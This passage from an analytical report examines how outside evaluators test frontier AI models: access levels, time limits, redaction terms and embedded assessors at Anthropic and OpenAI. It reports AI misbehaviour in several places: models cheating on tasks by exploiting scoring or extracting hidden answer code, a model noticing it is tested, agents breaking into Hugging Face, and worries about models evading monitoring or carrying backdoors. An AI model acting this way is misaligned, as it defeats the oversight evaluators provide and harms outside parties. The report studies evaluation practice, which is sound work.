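| 1% | 82% | 13% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 14% |

An evaluator who sees 20 failures in a row can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 14%. After 200 failures, the limit falls to about 1.5%.

Whether a 5% success rate is dangerous depends on the task. A hacker can easily run a program again and again and will know when it has worked. Someone trying to grow a virus may lose weeks and expensive materials with each failure, so the same success rate would be less useful to them. Developers allow for repeated attempts in some of their own tests. OpenAI gave its reasoning model o3 credit for solving a hacking challenge if it succeeded within 12 attempts, and by that measure o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges.

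Query limits and short deadlines both reduce the number of attempts an evaluator can make. If each attempt at a simulated break-in takes six hours and the developer's limits allow ten to run at once, 200 attempts at a single task take five days of continuous running. With a week of access, that leaves two days to set up the test, read the results and repeat anything that went wrong. An evaluator with several tasks to cover would have to make far fewer attempts at each.

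Grey-box access, which lets evaluators see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, can reduce the number of queries they need. If a model answers a multiple-choice question directly, an evaluator can see from one query that a given answer has a 5% chance, instead of estimating this from hundreds of queries. This helps less with a long task, where success depends on thousands of steps and the model may take a different path each time.

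Even many attempts can mislead if they all share the same flaw. A model might fail a task 200 times without the right tools but often complete it with them. OpenAI therefore describes its results for o3 as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also warns that its usual margin-of-error calculation can make results look too certain when a model makes only a few attempts and fails nearly all of them.

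Some failures are so rare that testers are unlikely to find them with any realistic number of queries. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives the example of a model that inserts a security flaw into code about once in a million requests. Testers would need roughly three million requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a popular model could receive that many from its users. Testers might not have to wait for the flaw to appear if they could learn to recognise the tendency from the model's internal data, but this is not yet an established method.

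### Model access, information and time

An evaluator who has full access to a model's internals for two days may learn less than one who can only query the model but has a month. Charnock and colleagues therefore describe access along three dimensions: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these dimensions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before.

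| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, including versions without safety training; read its full reasoning; switch filters on and off | Dangerous topics in the training data; the system prompt; short statements about internal tests; how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it on their own data; see token probabilities and the filters' responses | How the developer ran its internal tests; settings for the model's tools | At least 20 business days |
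| AL3 | Examine and change its activations; fine-tune it towards goals of their own design; inspect the filters directly | Detailed contents of the datasets; full internal test reports; rules on which staff can use the model | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. They suggest AL3 for the largest jumps in ability, or when the release decision depends on the result.

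A developer can partly make up for a weakness in one dimension of access with strength in another. For example, token probabilities let evaluators learn more from fewer queries, which helps if time is short. But some kinds of access have no substitute. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently, may be very hard to find through queries, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset.

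Researchers define the terms in the table differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. A company that advertises "grey-box testing" could therefore mean different levels of access. A list of what the evaluators could do is more informative than the label, and Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without one.

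### How the levels relate to the EU Code

The European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits developers that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code accepts three standards as appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, and treat AL1 as the minimum the Code requires.

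Parts of AL1 come fairly directly from the Code, which says 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. The Code also says signatories should provide the model's system prompt, training data and past test results where these suit the risk and the type of test.

Other parts are Charnock and colleagues' own inference. For monitoring after release, the Code requires developers to give evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should get the same before release, because the cost and security risk would be similar. That is reasonable, but a developer could reply that the Code specifies this access only for monitoring after release. Their more basic inference, that querying before release is required at all, is based on what leading developers already seem to do.

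AL2 matches the state of the art even less closely. Different developers have at various times offered fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over how a model selects its words. Charnock and colleagues combine these into one level but don't identify a developer that has given an evaluator all of them. They place white-box access beyond the state of the art because they know of no closed model on which outsiders have tried it.

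They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, that they relied on public information about current practice, and that meeting the first or second standard may not be enough to comply. If "best practice" means what leading developers commonly do, as they read it, developers can lower the standard by all giving evaluators less. This makes the 20-day figure more useful, since anyone can check it by counting the days.

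### What developers have allowed in practice

By that measure, most of the known tests of 2025 were too short. In February, METR received an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before release. Its evaluation of o3, in April, lasted three weeks (about 15 business days), according to The Decoder. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR still complained that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

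Other testers of o3 may have had less time. TechBriefly (2025), relaying unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had cut some tests to under a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Testers had needed two months to find GPT-4's concerning abilities. This evidence is second-hand. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, defended the company's balance of speed and thoroughness. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had made its testing more efficient through automation. Automation helps developers and evaluators run familiar tests, but outside evaluators still need time to design new ones.

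Evaluators can miss rare behavior if they run too few test cases. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1–2% of test cases, for example by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. At that rate, an evaluator with only 20 test cases would probably have seen no cheating.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even shorter outside test. Anthropic gave AISI an early version on 22 September 2025, and Fortune (2025) dates the model's release to the week before 6 October. Anthropic's card describes the notice given to AISI and Apollo as "fairly short". Charnock and colleagues put the time at less than a week in one part of their paper and one week in another. The card gives no start date for Apollo, so the evidence of a short test is firmer for AISI.

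In AISI's scenarios, the model said unprompted 16.6% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo found that the model deceived people less often than earlier models did, but could not rule out that it behaved better because it had noticed the test. Longer access would have let both groups build more realistic scenarios, but querying alone might not have shown whether noticing the test changed the model's behavior, because a model can react to a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's staff looked for such reactions in the model's internal data, which AISI and Apollo, as far as is known, could not do.

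Evaluators often receive an unfinished model, so their results may not apply to the final one. The Decoder reported that a former OpenAI employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that the versions were nearly identical. Anthropic found no significant differences between the early and final versions of Sonnet 4.5 on the behaviours that it and the evaluators had studied. If outsiders could rerun a few tests on the final model, they could quickly check whether their results still apply.

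OpenAI gave evaluators more access and information in later tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company provided models with fewer safeguards, selected internal results and, for several organisations, direct access to the model's reasoning. For GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was unlikely to be hiding its abilities.

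METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. This time it had the final version of the model, a version it calls "railfree" (apparently without the usual safety restrictions), the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's software for running the model, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR was testing Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

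| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

An evaluator who looked only at the final scores could have reported a time horizon more than 20 times longer than METR's usual method gives. METR considered none of the figures robust. Even with the extra access, it relied partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress when it judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

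METR's list includes no activations, token probabilities or fine-tuning, so it still had black-box access to the model on Charnock and colleagues' scale, though with unusually good supporting information. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected Sol's misbehaviour and told METR about internal incidents. But it warned that if a later model appeared to behave much better, outsiders would need to know whether the model had improved or had learned to evade monitoring. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't show which, because finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

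### Leaks, theft and staff time

Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator given a version of the model that answers every request could use it to plan an attack, and a careless evaluator could leak weaknesses found in a filter. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry technical knowledge from one to another. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and structure, and researchers have shown how activations and gradients (the signals used to adjust a model in training) can help someone reconstruct parts of it.

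The most serious leak would be the theft of a model's weights. People who worry about catastrophic risk therefore have reasons both to let evaluators examine a model thoroughly and to keep the weights from them. Casper and colleagues think developers can do both. An evaluator could send an analysis to the developer's servers and receive the results without holding a copy of the weights. Evaluators could also develop their tests on a mock model and then have the developer run them on the real one.

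For work that needs direct access, evaluators could use a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear site visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors. They also point to financial auditors, who see clients' secrets under confidentiality rules backed by law. Companies could also give evaluators temporary accounts and log everything they do. Developers already trust their own employees with much of the information evaluators would see, even though competitors regularly recruit them.

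These comparisons show that other industries manage similar risks, but they don't prove that the technical safeguards are ready. Casper and colleagues describe designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open problem. Some of the more advanced privacy tools are still slow on large models. Several members of Casper's group worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access. Developers have an interest too. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

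AL2 looks achievable sooner. Charnock and colleagues consider it within reach because existing safeguards can handle the remaining risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses. However, governments can protect secrets better than most small nonprofits, so developers may reasonably ask private evaluators to meet security standards first.

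Security is a poor explanation for short deadlines and low query limits. An evaluator who already uses a model through an interface learns few additional secrets from having four weeks instead of one. Longer tests mainly take up computing power and supervisors' time, and they can delay a release while competitors catch up. A developer with no concern about leaks would face the same problems, so commercial pressure probably explains more of the short deadlines than the safety agenda does. Developers could reduce the staff time, though not the delay, by appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms.

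Even if a developer grants full access, outside evaluators may lack the computing equipment and expertise to run some tests. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with it, a test that few organisations outside the major developers could run. OpenAI showed evaluators its methods and results over several weeks rather than asking them to repeat the work. It changed its process in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. Reviewers could catch mistakes this way, but they still depended on OpenAI to run the experiments and report them accurately.

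## Who chooses the evaluators and controls their findings

In July and August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI let them read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They described several flaws in a 61-page report for the company. The public got only a broad summary, 72 days after the work ended. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not reveal on their own whether it had done so.

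The two researchers had unusually deep access but little freedom to tell anyone what they had learned. In February 2025, by contrast, METR tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 without the company's involvement. METR had no inside information, but DeepSeek had no say over the tests or the report.

### What makes an evaluator independent

Deeper access helps an evaluator find problems, but the public also has to be able to trust what the evaluator reports. Several conditions affect this, and an evaluator can meet some of them without the others:

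- Who selects the evaluator? A developer that chooses its own can avoid its harshest critics.
- Who pays? An evaluator that lives on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy.
- Who sets the questions? A narrow brief can keep an honest evaluator away from the worst problems.
- Whom may the evaluator speak to? Employees often know about failures that no document records.
- Who may cut the report? A developer that can remove trade secrets may be able to remove embarrassing evidence too.

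METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, and it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it does accept free access and tokens from developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A developer that stopped cooperating would not bankrupt METR, but it could deny METR access to unreleased models.

METR's public list of model evaluations has 15 entries since 2023. Twelve concern OpenAI or Anthropic models, and METR carried out all 12 in partnership with the developers. The other three, done without company involvement, concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

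### METR's report on four companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) contains a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms in detail, including those that weakened the evaluators' own position.

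Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. The work then went through three steps:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.
3. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

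The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this an improvement, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval. After the companies saw the draft, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

But any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. The option to leave also gave METR a reason to keep the participants content. Companies could also remove or anonymise their private information, and METR disclosed these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without notice.

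METR also chose to limit what it reported. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions to protect its working relationships. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful editor might have cut the weak claims anyway, but the missing comparisons are a bigger loss because a customer or legislator would probably want to know which company was doing worst.

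METR stands by its finding that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, though the agents could not have made those operations very hard to stop. METR designed the exercise and chose the question itself, which may help explain why it could publish a finding unfavorable to the industry despite weak terms.

### The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

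OpenAI had more control over the investigation of the July incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. It asked METR and Redwood to investigate and told them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood wrote 91 pages, mainly about how the agents had worked together. OpenAI covered the period before the attack and the days after it in its own 37-page report, so the public has only the company's account of how it responded.

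The outside team consisted of two people from METR and one from Redwood. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* adds that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

The team had too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One member, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reported. With a longer stay, the team would still have needed AI help but would have had more time to check the results.

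OpenAI removed non-public information from the team's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access they eventually received, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

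METR and Redwood had to weigh a franker report on one incident against their chances of investigating the next. Air accident investigators don't face that choice, because the law requires them to investigate the next crash whether or not the airline liked their last report. The public can't judge whether METR and Redwood struck the right balance without knowing what they softened. But the report was not a whitewash. Tomek Korbak, the OpenAI researcher who was the team's main technical contact at the company, credited the outsiders with revealing the scale of the incident.

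### Testing by government institutes

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States are in a stronger financial position because taxpayers fund them, but they still largely need developers' agreement to test unreleased closed models. In August 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that OpenAI would let CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, examine its next frontier model early. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with both institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs on tests of o3, and that outside testers received early versions of the model as well as release candidates.

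OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI therefore decides which findings are relevant enough for its own system cards. AISI's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly reached the public through Anthropic's system card. Institutes like AISI have more freedom with open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which they can test without anyone's permission.

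An evaluator that is independent of the developer may also lack independence from the government. CAISI is part of the administration that ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Those actions may not have affected CAISI's tests, but they give the government an interest in the results. The institutes have good reason to keep attack methods secret, but they could publish how long they had access to a model, what they asked for and what the developer refused.

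### The promises of September 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Such evaluators are called embedded assessors.

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, leading AI executives and President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord made independent evaluation one of its four safety measures but did not explain how such evaluation should work.

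In a public letter in September, evaluators set out minimum conditions for their work, including broad access to developers, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to found modern AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private negotiations than in their public promises. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the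 full text of reports and said it redacted confidential information as standard practice.

The companies feared that assessors would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Technology companies commonly bar outside firms from sharing trade secrets, so commercial secrecy explains most of this caution. Security concerns may explain some of it. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

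A trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, a developer might discover a training method that makes a model more capable but also teaches it to hide its mistakes. Competitors would want to know the method, but an assessor could hardly explain the danger without describing the method.

### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic's first announced partner was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, but in September the two had yet to settle what Faculty could see or publish. METR got further. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

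- At the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- At the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public.
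- At the highest tier, evaluators have similar publication rights and also work with roughly the access of an employee. Only METR had reached this tier by mid-October.

Anthropic asks that evaluators of frontier models be expert and financially and operationally independent. It also accepts that they need freedom to publish and enough access to understand how it trained and safeguarded its models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily work better than its legal position, because a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic made its offer voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

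The tiers create a similar problem. A new evaluator starts under Anthropic's editorial control, and the company decides whether to move it to a higher tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. Building trust before sharing secrets is sensible, but an evaluator hoping to move up has a reason to soften its criticism.

METR's earlier reviews provide some evidence that it would publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated version, and explained the differences. It published both because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluators had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and Anthropic's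 answers to more than two dozen questions.

On 5 November METR published its work on how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The findings alarmed some people in the field and led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR's position inside the company evidently did not stop it from publishing uncomfortable findings.

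### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He considers the four organisations credible but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

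In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The assessments differ in subject and terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
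|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, speaking to approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
| METR | The monitoring of AI systems | Preliminary agreement only |
| Transluce, a research lab | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models behave as intended | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
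| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings | Monitoring training runs and correcting unwanted behaviour | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Goodfire's role looks closer to consulting than auditing, since its main audience is the company it is examining. According to reports, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a past or possible future bid is a conflict of interest that readers of its findings should know about.

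Critics focused on the restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An engineer may mention a failed test to a colleague on Slack months before anyone writes a formal report about it, if anyone does. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team.

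Apollo has published its terms in some detail, so they can be set beside METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | OpenAI approves a list of staff; Apollo must involve the company before any substantive talk with others who approach it |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | Material it withholds because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property |
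| Power over publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance | Can request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the assessor can say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

The right to explain redactions is valuable because if OpenAI removed the evidence for a finding, Apollo could still publish the finding and warn readers that they can't check it. METR and Redwood could not have done this under the July and August pilot at OpenAI. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

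The rule on conversations is harder to defend. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it makes staff much less useful as a source on matters that nobody wrote down.

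OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments. It told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships and to share what it learned so that the industry could develop best practices. It added that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved lists.

No binding standard existed, but OpenAI had several proposals and precedents to draw on. The evaluators' letter was two months old. In October METR had published proposals that called for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic had announced its terms a month earlier. OpenAI knew of METR's broader design, because it acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Starting with a pilot is reasonable, but the lack of a standard does not explain why the pilot gave assessors less freedom to talk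 to staff than Anthropic had already given METR.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Even without an approved list, employees may keep quiet if they think talking to an evaluator could get them fired. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The early reports did not identify the information or the organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

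Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

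Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the three said, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside assessors.

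OpenAI rejected their account the next day. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter covered and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They gave no further details, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

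Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. OpenAI may have found a serious violation that it can't describe without revealing more confidential information or exposing itself to a lawsuit. The three may also be right that the company used its rules as a pretext. Each side benefits if people believe its version, and neither has published the investigation's findings.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. Korbak's job was to deal with METR, and OpenAI dismissed him, by his account, over how he did it. Colleagues who read that may decide to tell assessors as little as possible. Approved lists could help by showing staff that they have permission to talk, but a designated contact like Korbak presumably thought he had permission too. Anthropic's rule looks safer for employees because it lets them share any information outside the listed categories. Researchers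 whom no company has invited face a separate legal risk for testing without permission.

### Which harms evaluators examine

The embedded assessors mostly study whether AI systems could escape control, deceive their developers or help someone build a weapon. None of the assessments that Anthropic or OpenAI has announced has discrimination, workers' rights, privacy or harm to consumers as a main subject. Faculty's planned work at Anthropic is the broadest and could touch on some of these harms, since it covers adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended.

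This emphasis predates the embedded programmes. In 2025, OpenAI listed the main subjects of outside testing for GPT-5 as long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception of overseers, laboratory planning and hacking. That August it offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new vulnerabilities in its gpt-oss models. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but noted that it did not emphasise common concerns such as child sexual abuse material, misinformation or unhealthy attachment to chatbots. She asked who decides which risks deserve attention and what counts as evidence.

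Loss-of-control researchers have a good case for the deepest access because much of the evidence they need is in training records and internal incidents that outsiders cannot see. By contrast, a researcher who suspects that a model favours male job applicants can use the public product to send it thousands of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender. The researcher would learn more from the training data, but can establish a lot without it.

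Other harms are harder to study from outside. A privacy expert would want to know what personal information the training data contains. Someone studying whether a chatbot worsens its users' depression would need real conversations, with names removed, and the company's related internal research. Anthropic excludes customer data even from METR's access. This protects customers, but a researcher studying harms to consumers under the same terms could not see the most relevant evidence. That researcher would need different terms, perhaps access to a secure dataset or the users' consent.

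Developers may also prefer questions about future catastrophes to questions that could help someone sue them now. This explanation is only partly convincing, because research into loss of control can create legal trouble too. California sued OpenAI in November and cited the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control.

A more direct explanation is that the companies made their promises in response to a safety scare and chose evaluators who specialise in that kind of danger. METR's funding has also allowed it to build a team for the work. There is little reason to think Anthropic and OpenAI would have given those desks to experts on discrimination or labour if they had ignored catastrophic risk. The safety agenda probably increased outside access overall, but nearly all of the new access went to people who study its concerns. Anthropic's early talks with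 Hugging Face could widen the range of people with access, since some Hugging Face researchers have studied who can afford and use AI models, but the two companies had not announced an agreement as of October.

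## Arguments that safety restrictions increase inequality

By the end of 2026, developers had given their strongest hacking tools to approved organisations and their most extensive outside access to people who study catastrophic risks. Critics of the safety agenda had warned of such outcomes since at least 2023. Some argue that restriction concentrates power in the companies and states that already control the best systems. Others argue that fear of a future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already harming, or that poorer countries lose the most when developers withhold models.

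### The whole model and the limited service

The power argument gets one of its fullest statements from Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, was answering *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper from the same year that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and licences as one way to enforce them. His argument has four premises:

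1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, so a regulator that insists on safety must keep the model itself from the public and allow only a limited service.
2. People who have the whole model can do far more than people who have the limited service.
3. Only rich organisations and thieves will get the whole model.
4. If AI becomes very powerful, the gap will widen until everyone else is unable to compete or defend themselves.

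Howard is right that no developer can make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse, just as no computer maker can prevent blackmail by email. But regulators can require less than that, and most safety rules only aim to make harm rarer. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 even though it expected someone to get around the model's safeguards eventually. Howard's argument is stronger for open-weight models. The white paper suggested keeping potentially dangerous capabilities out of open models until safe deployment was "demonstrably feasible". Anyone can fine-tune an open model for any purpose, so its developer may never be able to demonstrate this, and a temporary restriction could become permanent.

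For most people, the gap between the whole model and the limited service has been smaller than Howard feared. Customers of Fable 5, for example, rarely ran into its safeguards. The gap is much wider for people who look for security flaws, and it may be widest for people who build AI. A developer can fine-tune its own model, study its activations and use it to make the next one, so Howard expected its lead to help it get further ahead. METR's November findings on how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic are consistent with that, though they cover only one company.

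The third premise is complicated because more than a few companies could get access to advanced models. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million and the annual revenue of the smallest company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest at $7 billion. By those figures, any company on the list could have trained such a model for about 1.4% of a year's revenue or less. Others could bribe or blackmail an employee to copy the weights. But if copying is as easy as Howard says, a restriction can't limit a model to a few companies for long. It would mainly keep the model from people who obey the law. That is a serious objection to restriction, but it concerns security more than concentration.

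So far, capable models have reached the public mostly by legal means. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by roughly two to seven months, which limits how far the holders of the best closed models can pull ahead. This limit depends on companies' willingness to keep publishing weights. The leading open models of 2026 came from companies such as Z.ai and Amazon, not from the volunteers who Howard hoped could train large models together over the internet, using the graphics cards in their gaming computers.

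Howard himself limits the fourth premise, since his warning about social collapse applies only if AI becomes by far the most powerful technology in history. His argument therefore needs an assumption that many safety researchers share and other critics of the agenda reject. If AI is important but not overwhelmingly powerful, he thinks the proposed rules would be unnecessary and might produce some regulatory capture, which society could tolerate. He also believed in 2023 that there was time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Waiting does little harm if that forecast is right. If it is badly wrong, the dangers from the models and from whoever controls them will both arrive sooner.

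Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI models instead of licensing their development. A person who did harm with a model would be liable, and an organisation that connected one to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He reasoned that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face incident is a difficult case for this view, because OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's systems during OpenAI's own test. Howard could call the test a use, but rules aimed at products and customers would not have covered it.

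### Whether open weights spread power

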